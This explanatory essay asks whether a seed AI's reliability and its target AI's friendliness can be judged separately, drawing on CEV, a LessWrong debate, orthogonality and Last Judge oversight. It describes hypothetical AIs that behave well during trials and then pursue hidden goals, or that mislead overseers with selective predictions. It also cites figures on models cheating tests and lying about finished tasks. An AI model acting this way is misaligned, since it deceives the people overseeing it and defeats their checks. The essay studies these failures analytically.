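# Can a seed AI's reliability and its target AI's friendliness be assessed separately?

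## What are a seed AI and a target AI, and what do "reliable" and "friendly" mean?

A seed AI is an AI system that designs or improves AI systems, sometimes including itself. The target AI is the resulting system, which then acts in the world. Both terms belong to the early theory of Friendly AI, a field that the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started around 2000 at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and treated seed AI as part of the same subject. Most people now refer to friendliness as alignment with human values.

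A group that uses a seed AI to build a powerful target AI needs confidence that the seed AI works as intended and that the target AI has good goals. If these could be assessed separately, engineers could test the seed AI much as they test a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run), without taking a view on ethics, and other people could examine the target AI without considering how it was built. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what "reliable" and "separately" mean.

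### The two-stage plan of 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the plan behind the question. In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everybody. An AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together, and it acts where those extrapolated wishes agree.

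Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" to mean a procedure that leads from facts about people to a conclusion about what they would want. The programmers have to supply the first one, the initial dynamic. He had in mind teaching a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate volition, and thought the task hopeless for ordinary programming. The programmers can adjust the initial dynamic for years, and it may improve itself in simple ways. In the second stage, the AI uses the dynamic to work out what procedure, or what code of any kind, humanity would want to run in the dynamic's place. The answer could be a better version of the same dynamic, a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or an orderly shutdown with nothing to follow.

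The seed is the AI that runs the initial dynamic, and the target is whatever it writes. This arrangement is appealing because the programmers need not be wise, or even right about ethics, as long as their dynamic is good enough to find its replacement. Yudkowsky granted that this is already a lot to ask, because the first version must answer extremely complex questions. He wanted a young AI never to guess when people's extrapolated wishes turn out too contradictory or unpredictable. It should leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. He also granted that different satisfactory initial dynamics might settle into different final ones. Two seed AIs could therefore each pass every reasonable check and still write different targets, so we could confirm that a seed AI works without knowing exactly which target it would write.

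Yudkowsky also divided the whole problem into three parts and ranked them by difficulty. The easiest part, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory, is the technical problem of keeping an invariant in a system that rewrites its own goals. An invariant is whatever stays the same through the rewriting, such as the criterion by which the system ranks outcomes. Choosing something good for the AI to do is harder, and CEV is his answer to that part. He thought the hardest part was designing a framework for an invariant that does not wipe out the human species as a side effect. For example, if the invariant is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them, the AI may end up filling the solar system with ever larger representations of total reward. If programmers train an AI to make people smile, tiny smiley faces may meet its goal just as well.

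His list of ways to cause a disaster includes a team whose theory is good enough for self-improvement that preserves an invariant with near certainty, but who don't understand enough to pick an invariant that does what they think it does. Their seed AI would have the wrong goal, but by one measure it would be flawless, because each version would pass that goal to the next without error.

Later writing moved CEV further from the start of a project. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, proposes CEV for a project's second AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", which does comparatively simple, limited jobs. A CEV system would have an open-ended mission and a goal that refers to itself, and even phrases like "know more" involve difficult value judgements that are easy to miss. It would probably have to run on top of a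 system that understands what its programmers mean, which would itself run on top of a system that learns goals. A builder with these layers can fail to work as intended at any of them.

### An exchange on LessWrong

Desrtopa's *Perfectly Friendly AI*, posted in the early 2010s on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, starts with an AI that creates a utopia for humans, then spreads into space and subjects other intelligent species to something they consider worse than death. Desrtopa cares about such beings and would count that as a major design failure. A commenter (apparently the user TheOtherDave, judging from later remarks in the thread) replied that the key question was how much one trusts the algorithm that extracted humanity's volition. If the algorithm is more reliable than one's own biased thinking, the commenter argued, then horror at the result is most plausibly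 a symptom of that bias.

Another participant objected that reliability and friendliness are separate questions. An AI might hold more accurate beliefs than people do, and be better at achieving goals, without sharing what people value for its own sake. It would then be reliable and unfriendly. TheOtherDave accepted this, but pointed out that under the CEV plan a "merely reliable" seed AI determines humanity's volition and constructs a self-improving target AI that maximises it. The target is then "Friendly if the seed AI is reliable, and not otherwise", so the questions are not entirely separable. (This simplifies the plan of 2004, in which the target need not maximise anything and need not even be an AI.)

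The objector wrote that if the AI's actions horrify you, that is fairly strong evidence that it extrapolated your values badly. TheOtherDave agreed, but added that perhaps nobody should start such a seed AI until they are confident enough to keep trusting it despite that kind of evidence. TheOtherDave compared this to hallucinating a vivid "call to prophecy" after a stroke, then asking whether the experience was more likely than not to match external events and finding the answer fairly clear under the circumstances. People may sometimes be right to doubt a moral reaction, as they sometimes are to doubt a perception.

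Both can be right, and a little probability shows how. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the seed is reliable, after the horror = odds before × P(horror | reliable) / P(horror | unreliable).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reliable seed AI has a 20% chance of producing something that horrifies you, and an unreliable one has a 90% chance. A horrifying result would then lower your confidence that the seed is reliable from 50% to about 18%, or from 99% to only about 96%.

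The main disagreement is over the figure of 0.2. The objector thought that people who have considered their own values should be able to predict that a reliable system will not horrify them. If that lowers the figure to 0.001, even the person who began at 99% falls to about 10%. In 2004, Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite, that something about the far future is bound to horrify people today however well things go, just as parts of the present would horrify a visitor from 1800. If good and bad outcomes horrify people about equally often, the ratio approaches one, and the horror is almost no evidence about the builder. The same problem affects his suggestion of a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can veto it.

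### Competence and fidelity

Much of the disagreement came from the word "reliable." The objector took it to mean competence, which is having accurate beliefs and effective methods, whatever goal they serve. TheOtherDave's seed AI also needs fidelity, which is using those beliefs and methods to do the job its programmers set, as they intended it, even when nobody checks.

Suppose developers ask a seed AI to design a system to run a town's hospital. The seed AI can accurately predict what the townspeople would say, after long reflection, about which patients doctors should treat first or how much they would spend to spare a dying relative pain. But it also has a goal the developers never intended, which is to acquire as much computing hardware as possible. So it designs a system that treats patients exactly as the town wishes during the year-long trial, then diverts the hospital's budget into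 hardware. The seed AI's goal causes this failure, not a false belief or a clumsy method.

A builder can also have fidelity without much competence. It follows its instructions as well as it can, but hands Fred box A because it understands people badly. People who know the right answers can often catch this sort of failure by asking questions. They wouldn't catch the hospital designer this way, because it would answer the same questions correctly every time. We usually call an instrument reliable because it has a record of accurate predictions, but for a seed AI such a record is good evidence of competence and much weaker evidence of fidelity.

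### Friendliness and the specification

A friendly AI has goals whose pursuit is good for people. Good behaviour during a trial is a sign of such goals, but the hospital system shows how misleading that sign can be. Desrtopa used a narrower definition, on which a Friendly AI shares "our" terminal values, the things people value for their own sake. Money is the standard contrast, since hardly anyone would want it if they couldn't spend it. In the *Perfectly Friendly AI* thread, one person objected that the word should cover any AI with humane values, including one built by aliens, and another was not sure that terminal values exist. These disagreements matter because an assessor can hardly check an AI against a standard that nobody has managed to state.

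The seed AI receives a specification, a formal or informal statement of what it is to build. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what people want. Yudkowsky worried about an initial dynamic that "works as designed, but not as planned", meaning one that passes verification but fails validation.

CEV's specification amounts to an instruction to find out what people want. Somebody still has to confirm that the procedure extrapolates volition, even though the specification seems to hand validation over to the builder. Yudkowsky noted that one could attach the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves.

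Arbital has a less fanciful example, in a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 and for which he credited Thomas Cederborg. CEV needs some way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. One candidate is a parliament in which delegates bargain, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for uncertainty between moral theories. In the original version the starting point for the bargaining is a lottery in which every delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99% the lottery is then worth at most

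0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to accept a bargain that gives the 1% the entire future, provided there is no hell in it. A seed AI could implement this specification without a single error and deliver everything to the people who had threatened the most harm, without their even meaning it as a threat.

A project also can't just revise its definition until the results look right. According to the same article, if this takes a dozen tries, the attempt that finally passes is probably the first one whose remaining flaws are hidden. A team that corrects the specification based on how the results look also loses some of its ability to detect mistakes.

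Recursive self-improvement adds a further difficulty because each improved AI makes the next improvement. The seed and the target are then the first and last AIs in a chain of successors, and value drift, an unintended change of goals from one version to the next, can occur at any step. Yudkowsky saw a close similarity between building an initial dynamic that can find a better one and building an AI smart enough to improve its own code. In his theory, the second problem is a special case of the first.

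### What "separately" can mean

A woman who knows no Russian has an English translation of a Russian contract. She understands that the translator's skill and honesty are different from the translation's accuracy. They are also independent in fact, up to a point. A poor translator may get this contract right by luck, although a skilled and honest one with a legible original will seldom get it badly wrong. But unless a friend who reads Russian can check the translation for her, almost all she has to judge its accuracy by is what she knows about the translator.

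The seed's reliability and the target's friendliness can likewise be separate in meaning, in fact, or in how we find out about them. Nobody on LessWrong denied that "reliable" and "friendly" differ in meaning. TheOtherDave's "if the seed AI is reliable, and not otherwise" is a claim about fact, that within the CEV plan the target is friendly exactly when the seed is reliable. For a developer, the question is mostly about evidence. Can anyone establish that the seed works as intended without judging the target's values, or judge the target without trusting the seed?

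An answer on one level does not settle the others. Even if reliability and friendliness were distinct concepts and largely independent facts, an assessor could not judge them separately if everything known about the target came from the seed, through design documents it wrote and tests it chose. The two facts could also be tightly linked while separate evidence is available on each, as when the friend reads the contract. A tight link can even help the assessor, since whatever people learn about the seed is then also evidence about the target.

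### Designed seeds and trained models

In 2004, a seed AI meant a machine that people would design by hand from a theory of intelligence and then teach. Yudkowsky's blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* presents the view behind this approach, that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, such as the discovery of how to represent causes and effects in a network of probabilities. The designers of such a system could point to the invariant in its code and try to prove that it survives each rewrite.

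Present-day AI is made differently. Developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network using large amounts of text and practice tasks, and the model's abilities and tendencies come from this adjustment. Developers can write down the goals they would like the model to have, but they do not put those goals into the network by hand, and they have to infer what it actually pursues from its behaviour or by studying its internals. Such models now help to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models, which makes them partial seed AIs. Building seed AIs this way resembles an approach in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, which lists searching for designs that work, without necessarily understanding why, and putting them together to get recursive self-improvement as a way to wipe out humanity.

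*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong critique of the Singularity Institute's strategy, discussed "heuristic" AI, which people assemble from methods that happen to work. It described Yudkowsky as thinking such AI could not be made safe, but argued for working on its safety anyway, in parallel with the theory, because the future would probably be one that nobody had predicted. Trained models are much closer to this heuristic AI than to the designed seed of 2004.

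With current models, the builder is also hard to separate from the product. A current model does part of the work on its successor while human engineers and other models do the rest, so it is often unclear which system, or which mixture of systems and people, an assessor should count as the builder. The successor is also often trained with much the same data and methods as the model that helped to make it, so a flaw in those methods can appear in both.

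## Does a reliable seed AI make the target AI friendly?

Three statements are useful for testing TheOtherDave's claim that the target AI is friendly exactly when the seed AI is reliable:

- R: the seed AI carries out its specification.
- S: the specification captures what people want.
- F: the target AI is friendly.

In these terms, F holds if and only if R does. The claim leaves out S, which makes it false as a general rule.

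R means that the target meets the specification. S, read strictly, means that every system that meets the specification is friendly. If both hold, F follows. S has to cover every such system because if a specification allows a thousand different systems and one of them is disastrous, a seed AI can follow it perfectly and still build that one.

Take again the seed AI that designs a system to run a town's hospital. Suppose the developers ask for a system that treats patients in the order the townspeople would endorse after long reflection, spends the whole budget on care and does nothing else. If this is everything the town wants from its hospital, and the seed AI builds what the developers asked for, the town gets a friendly system.

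Suppose the developers ask instead for the lowest possible number of recorded deaths per admission. The seed AI carries this out just as faithfully, and the new system turns away the sickest patients and sends dying people home a day early. R holds here without S, and the target is not friendly. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that King Midas had the same problem when he got exactly what he wished for and then couldn't eat. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions real video-game agents that move in circles indefinitely because circling collects rewards, although the designers wanted them to play the game.

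The hospital can also turn out well by luck. A seed AI that secretly wants computing hardware might design a system to divert the budget after the trial, but make a coding mistake that prevents the diversion. Or the developers might ask for few recorded deaths, and a careless seed AI might ignore the request and copy the rules of a well-run hospital elsewhere, which happen to be what the town wanted. In both cases the target AI is friendly even though the seed AI is unreliable. So a reliable seed AI produces a friendly target only if the specification is right, and an unreliable one usually doesn't produce a friendly target but occasionally can.

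TheOtherDave's claim sounded right because CEV's specification refers to what people would want, so it is natural to call the seed AI reliable only if it gets this right. But that makes S part of R, and the claim becomes close to true by definition. The claim also stops being useful to an engineer, who can no longer check R as one would test a compiler.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction between two kinds of failure. In a commentary printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Colin Allen summarises them as "philosophical failure" (choosing the wrong target) and "technical failure" (wrongly assuming that a system will work well outside the conditions it was tested in). A philosophical failure is a failure of S. The hospital system that behaves well for a year and then diverts the budget shows how a technical failure can hide a failure of R. Allen finds the distinction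 hard to fault but compares it to telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high, because it gives no practical advice on avoiding either failure.

### The orthogonality thesis

The argument for assessing the seed and the target separately rests largely on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible.

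Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is roughly competence. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

Some people find Bostrom's thesis implausible because they expect a very intelligent being to discover what is right and then want to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anybody to act without some desire. The thesis fits well with Hume's view but doesn't depend on it, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a future Tuesday.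 He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest ache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning.

If Bostrom is right, a team can test how well a seed AI writes code, predicts experimental results and designs networks without taking a view on ethics, because its goals don't affect how well it can do these things. For the same reason, the tests give almost no evidence about whether the target AI will be friendly.

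The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that someone who knew how to build a superintelligent agent could easily give it a goal of their choice.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make the main objection to the orthogonality thesis. They think the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. But people who worry about superintelligence usually mean general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more. People can reflect on their goals and revise them. Somebody brought up to do nothing but count grains of sand could realize there were better things to do. A system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to do this too. Müller and Cannon also ask how a purely instrumental system would become so dangerous, since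 a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board.

If they are right, competence and friendliness are harder to separate. This would be welcome, because a developer who found that a seed AI was generally intelligent would have some reason to expect it to have sensible goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI needs some standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it would nearly always keep its goal. He allows some exceptions. If a far more powerful AI captured the paperclip maker and threatened to destroy it, but offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips to start caring about ecosystems, the paperclip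 maker would accept and rewrite its goal.

In a related reply, Dung argues that a superintelligence might answer ethical questions better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers, but the orthogonality thesis only requires that it might not care about the answers. Both replies seem right about an AI that judges everything else by one clear final goal, but they are less convincing about a mind with many partly conflicting goals. Häggström grants that people may not have final goals, and it isn't obvious that a trained neural network has one either.

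Another argument that intelligence leads to goodness comes from metaethics. Suppose moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is correct and a superintelligence can know those truths. Suppose also that internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it, is correct. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would want to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% leaned against it.

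Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what we should call a moral judgement. If an AI explains fluently that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, a strict internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the AI is just as dangerous under either description.

Heylighen has a newer objection based on language models, which learn human values along with human knowledge from text that people wrote. If someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest machines and materials. He thinks there is no chance at all that it will suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He also argues that any mind needs a sense of what is relevant, which language models get from people. Without one, an agent that judged every possible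 action only by its effect on the number of paperclips would have more possibilities to consider than any computer could examine.

This is a good reason to expect a model that learns from text to acquire knowledge and values together, but a weaker reason to expect the two to stay linked. Heylighen himself thinks that forcing a language model to maximise a single measure would bring back the Midas problem, and that stronger pressure makes shortcuts more likely. Developers apply this kind of pressure when they train a model further by reinforcement learning, as they usually do after it has learned from text. The model gets rewards for some outputs and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. If developers reward a seed AI for its successor's test scores, they are training it to maximise a single measure.

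### Knowing and caring

Suppose somebody asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values, and the result is terrible. The genie was intelligent enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and it had nothing against the person. The short explanation on LessWrong was that the genie knows, but doesn't care. It understands what the person meant, possibly better than the person does, but that understanding has no effect on its goals.

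Telling the seed AI to become friendly once it is intelligent enough to understand what that means doesn't fix this by itself, because the programmers have to give the instruction at the start, in a form that makes the seed act on it. If they do this by listing signs of friendliness and one of the signs is wrong, the system will later understand their mistake and be able to predict that they would have wanted a different list. But it will have no reason to change unless it already cares about what they meant.

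Some people on LessWrong thought a system this confused would never become powerful, because it would make equally bad mistakes about everything else. But the world corrects mistakes about facts much more readily than mistakes about goals. A seed AI with false beliefs about its own circuits may burn them out, and one that misunderstands programming will write code that crashes, but one with the wrong goal can go on writing excellent code. One commenter imagined a program that predicts the path of a tennis ball perfectly but, because of one wrong instruction, uses that prediction to move the racket out of the way every time.

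R therefore requires a seed AI both to understand its specification and to act on it. As with the hospital designer, correct answers to an assessor's questions are evidence only that the seed AI understands the specification.

People first made this argument when they expected to write a seed AI's goals before it could understand ordinary language. Developers can now describe what they want in English to a language model that is not yet superintelligent, and it will understand most of what they mean. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues, following Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, that language models have a high degree of moral understanding and are much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals. This makes S easier to achieve, because a mistake in the wording no longer has to ruin the result.

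A reliable seed AI doesn't remove the problem of making the target AI care about what people want, as well as understand it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from two AI companies on how their models handle impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples. Both models could very likely have explained, if asked, that users don't want this. Impossible tasks are unusual, and cheating on a test is far less serious than turning people into paperclips, but in these cases understanding the request was not enough to make the models act as users wanted.

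### When the standard of success is a value judgement

The orthogonality thesis helps to separate competence from friendliness. Fidelity is harder to separate, and how much harder depends on the job.

Suppose developers ask a seed AI to make a program run faster. An assessor can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the outputs match and compare the times. Two assessors who disagree about ethics will get the same result. Someone had to decide that only the outputs and the running time mattered, but the assessor can score the work without revisiting that decision.

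Now suppose the seed AI's job is to find out what people value and build a system that pursues it. To check whether it has done this, an assessor has to compare the system it built with what people value. Measuring its speed or checking for matching outputs can't settle that comparison, so scoring fidelity here requires a judgement about values.

Many technical jobs fall somewhere between these two. *Value-laden*, a LessWrong article, gives the example of people wanting an AI to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably isn't very important, but most people would consider a 5% rise in serotonin important if it noticeably changed how the patient felt. An AI could know all the chemistry and still not know which of the two changes to avoid.

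One could reply that what people value is just a fact about them. An anthropologist can accurately report what a village thinks about marriage without agreeing, and a colleague can check the report by asking the villagers. This works fairly well for people's current values, but CEV is about what improved versions of the villagers would want, and the colleague can't interview those versions.

The assessor also has to decide which changes in a person count as improvements. Suppose a villager gives up her religion after a year of reading philosophy. Two assessors could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether the change was an improvement. They would then disagree about whether the seed AI had carried out its specification, and no further test of the seed AI would settle it.

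The developers could decide such questions themselves and write the answers into the specification. Checking R would then be much more like timing a program, but S would depend on a great many answers. Heylighen shows how quickly the decisions multiply even for someone buying an ordinary product, who may care about its price, safety, beauty, sustainability and many other things. With only 24 criteria, the buyer would still have to put a number on elegance and decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they use in making decisions, so they couldn't write them all down however long they tried.

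A vague specification, such as "build what people would want", is therefore easy to agree with, but it is hard to tell whether a seed AI has carried it out. If developers make the specification more precise, it becomes easier to check a system against but harder to endorse. The added precision moves the value judgement from R to S and cannot eliminate it.

This needn't be a serious obstacle when people's judgement is good. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone can define exactly what makes it one. Similarly, an assessor doesn't need a theory of ethics to notice that a hospital is turning away its sickest patients. The difficult tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically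 wrong, and working out what humanity would want after long reflection is very likely one of them.

Bowkis and colleagues also explain why alignment research is harder to check than capability research. Capability researchers train a model, measure its performance, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful, but they can't safely let it try. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about how the powerful model would behave.

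An AI that learns this work from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. So a seed AI could have no hidden goal and still get human values wrong, most often where its assessors would get them wrong too.

Researchers can define part of the work more precisely by agreeing on measures in advance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) takes this approach with ten known failures, using public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. The results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and the benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use. Anyone can score an AI on such a benchmark without settling a moral question, but only because someone has already decided which failures to include and what counts as a failure.

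In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, Dung argues that values strongly influence empirical alignment research as a whole and that researchers don't handle this influence well. He wants researchers to be open about their values and to let people outside the field, including the public, criticise them.

### What if the result horrifies people?

The simplest way for most people to judge a target AI would be by their own reaction to what it does. If they are horrified, the cause could be an unreliable seed AI or a flawed specification, so it helps to give each a separate probability. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

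Suppose a team is 95% confident of R and 80% confident of S, and treats the two as independent. (If the seed builds in many rounds, the 95% has to cover all of them.) If both hold, the target is friendly. If either fails, there is a 1% chance that it is friendly by luck. Then

P(F) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.01 ≈ 0.76.

Better engineering can't raise P(F) much. Even if the team became certain of R, P(F) would rise only to about 0.80, because the specification would still have a one in five chance of being wrong.

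P(F) also depends on the figure for luck. Someone who agrees with Heylighen might think that a language model built to a faulty specification would still keep most of the human values it learned from text. If they therefore raise the figure from 1% to 50%, P(F) becomes 0.88.

Now suppose that 30% of good outcomes would horrify people, and 90% of bad ones. The team runs the seed AI with the original figures, and the result horrifies them. Their new estimate is

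P(F | horror) = (0.762 × 0.3) / (0.762 × 0.3 + 0.238 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52.

They should now think the target is about as likely to be friendly as not. By the same method, confidence in the seed AI (R) falls only from 95% to about 90%, while confidence in the specification (S) falls from 80% to about 60%. With these numbers, horror is stronger evidence that the developers asked for the wrong thing than that the seed AI extrapolated people's values badly. Both participants on LessWrong took it as evidence of bad extrapolation.

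TheOtherDave's suggestion was to wait until even horror couldn't shake one's trust. Suppose a team starts with P(F) at 0.9999. Horror then lowers it only to about 0.9997, so the suggestion is at least consistent. It would take nine independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as this one, to bring the team below 50%. (Nine people who are horrified by the same thing would not count as nine.)

But it's very hard to see how a team could justify starting at 0.9999. If R and S are equally likely to fail, each can have only about one chance in 20,000 of failing. Engineers might conceivably achieve that for R if the job has a clear standard of success. For S, the team has to rely on human moral judgement, and horror is one form of it. If people's judgement is good enough to make them nearly certain of the specification, it shouldn't be so poor that 30% of good outcomes horrify them. If only one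 good outcome in a thousand did, horror would lower even 0.9999 to about 0.92.

A team can also pass TheOtherDave's test for a bad reason. Its members might be only 76% confident that the target will be friendly, but think good and bad outcomes are equally likely to horrify them. Horror then wouldn't change their estimate, so they would pass the test while still facing a 24% chance of an unfriendly AI. Before anyone runs the seed, it would be better to ask directly how likely the target is to be friendly, and to require a very high probability.

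Even a team that really did start at 0.9999 shouldn't necessarily ignore its horror, because after taking it into account there is still about one chance in 3,300 that the target is unfriendly. If stopping a friendly AI would mean a few years' delay, and leaving an unfriendly one running would mean the end of humanity, many people would want to stop the target at those odds, if they still could.

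## Can people judge the target AI without trusting the seed AI?

A target AI is much easier to stop before anyone has started it. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered giving this job to a Last Judge, a person who would look at the outcome the AI predicts and answer with a single bit, 1 to run it or 0 not to. The programmers would choose somebody tolerant and broad-minded. If the extrapolation went wrong, CEV could in theory do terrible things, but not until the Last Judge agreed.

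### The Last Judge

The judge can only approve or reject the outcome because Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to stop the AI without steering it. If judges could send an outcome back with corrections, the future would come to suit the judges. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who honestly want to avoid a mistake and expect a wiser humanity to turn to Islam. They would be tempted to check the predicted outcome for this and reject anything else. Yudkowsky would strongly advise them not to, and he tried to follow the same advice himself.

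People can also steer the result by repeatedly using a veto. Choosing among n finished designs gives them log<sub>2</sub> n bits of influence. Yudkowsky would allow a team about three tries (1.6 bits) and thought it should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen (4 bits). One person on LessWrong was more relaxed, saying that if the judge sees that the AI is going to torture people, the programmers can fix the bug and try again. This seems sensible for an obvious bug, but Arbital's warning about hidden flaws applies to a long series of repairs.

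Yudkowsky's main worry was that a veto would let people with the values of the past block moral progress. Suppose an American abolitionist in 1800 could see the America of 2000. She might be glad that slavery was gone, but most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. As Last Judge, she could have seen the future accurately, misjudged its value, and vetoed the change she had spent her life working for. Choosing a broad-minded judge would help, but her contemporaries might well have considered her broad-minded.

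Yudkowsky also described a case that a judge today would find difficult. An AI that followed each infant's individual wishes might let babies develop into something other than human adults, because babies don't yet want to grow up. The judge would see the grieving parents, read wise-sounding philosophical arguments for the policy, and have to decide whether this was a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of the answers wrong.

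His general rule was to trust nothing, including information and moral principles, "until you see that it works better than you do." Programmers shouldn't irrevocably start a Friendly AI until they verify that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. They should also test the whole system, because parts that work well separately may fail together. He was unsure whether this process would need a Last Judge, and expected the theory of Friendly AI to settle that question.

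Programmers could apply this rule to ordinary bugs by having a colleague plant some in a program and seeing whether the programmers or the AI find more. This is much harder with moral mistakes, because no colleague has a list of the right answers.

The judge also has to learn what the AI would do. If the seed AI that designed the town's hospital system also makes the prediction, it can show the judge a well-run hospital and leave out that the budget goes into computing hardware. Another person on LessWrong wrote that the veto gives safety only if the judge can't be mistaken about the results of running the AI. The judge must also be willing to give up the benefits to nearly everyone, themselves included, to protect even one person from torture.

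The size of this problem is easy to see with the figures used earlier, where the target had a 76% chance of being friendly and 30% of good outcomes and 90% of bad ones horrified people. Suppose the judge vetoes whatever is horrifying. If the predictions are honest, then

P(friendly | approved) = (0.762 × 0.7) / (0.762 × 0.7 + 0.238 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96.

Even a judge who is completely independent of the seed AI can be useless if the evidence depends on the seed AI. If the seed AI can make half of the bad outcomes look like good ones, the judge's approval raises the estimate only to about 85%. If it can do this with all of them, approval is no evidence and the estimate stays at 76%.

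### A four-step test

Two people on LessWrong discussed a version of this check that uses a whole group of people. One of them summarised the other's proposal roughly as follows:

1. Run the seed AI on a group of people to extract their values.
2. Simulate an optimiser, an AI that pursues those values.
3. Show the group a detailed log of the simulation, or ask them about their preferences and compare the answers with it.
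4. Use the results to decide whether to run the optimiser in the real world.

The person who wrote this summary saw two difficulties with the test. First, the simulator must be reliable. If a flaw makes the simulated world wonderful when the real one would be awful, people will endorse what they see in the simulation and get the awful world. Second, if the seed AI had written the simulator, the group would again have to trust the seed AI.

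The proposer replied that a program could instead print out what the AI would do in various situations, and a sample of people could check whether they endorsed it. This is much easier than simulating a world, and the people could choose the situations themselves. They might ask the hospital system from the earlier example which of two patients should go first, or whether to spend money on a new scanner or on more nurses, and it would pass all of these cases. But the critic didn't think good answers to such questions would show that the AI would behave well once it could change the real world.

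The other difficulty remains even if the simulation is perfect and the seed AI has extracted the right values. When the group reads the log, some people are delighted and others are appalled. Some had expected more of whatever they hold sacred, but suppose that the computer knows best. Others want trivial changes or aren't interested. It isn't clear whether the AI has passed, and the critic admitted to having been stuck on this step for years.

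The critic didn't think we should expect people to approve of their own extrapolated values. Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's principles fit their judgements about particular cases. Someone who thinks for twenty minutes gets less far towards it than someone who thinks for ten years, or two hundred. A longer extrapolation removes more stupid ideas, but people as they are now are also less likely to endorse the result.

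The critic concluded from this that the test was pointless. A seed AI that isn't better than people at knowing what they want is the wrong thing to have built, and if it is better, people should do what it recommends, just as they should stop overriding a self-driving car once it drives better than they do.

This conclusion is premature because people can count crashes to find out whether a car drives better than they do, but they have no similar record for a machine that extracts values. Their own reaction to what it produces is therefore one of the few checks available.

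The proposer was more optimistic about people's reactions, arguing that many ideas, such as life extension and marrying for love, are hard to think of but easy to recognise as good once suggested. This is true of some moral progress, but many parents in earlier centuries firmly rejected marriage for love, and plenty of people today don't want to live for several hundred years.

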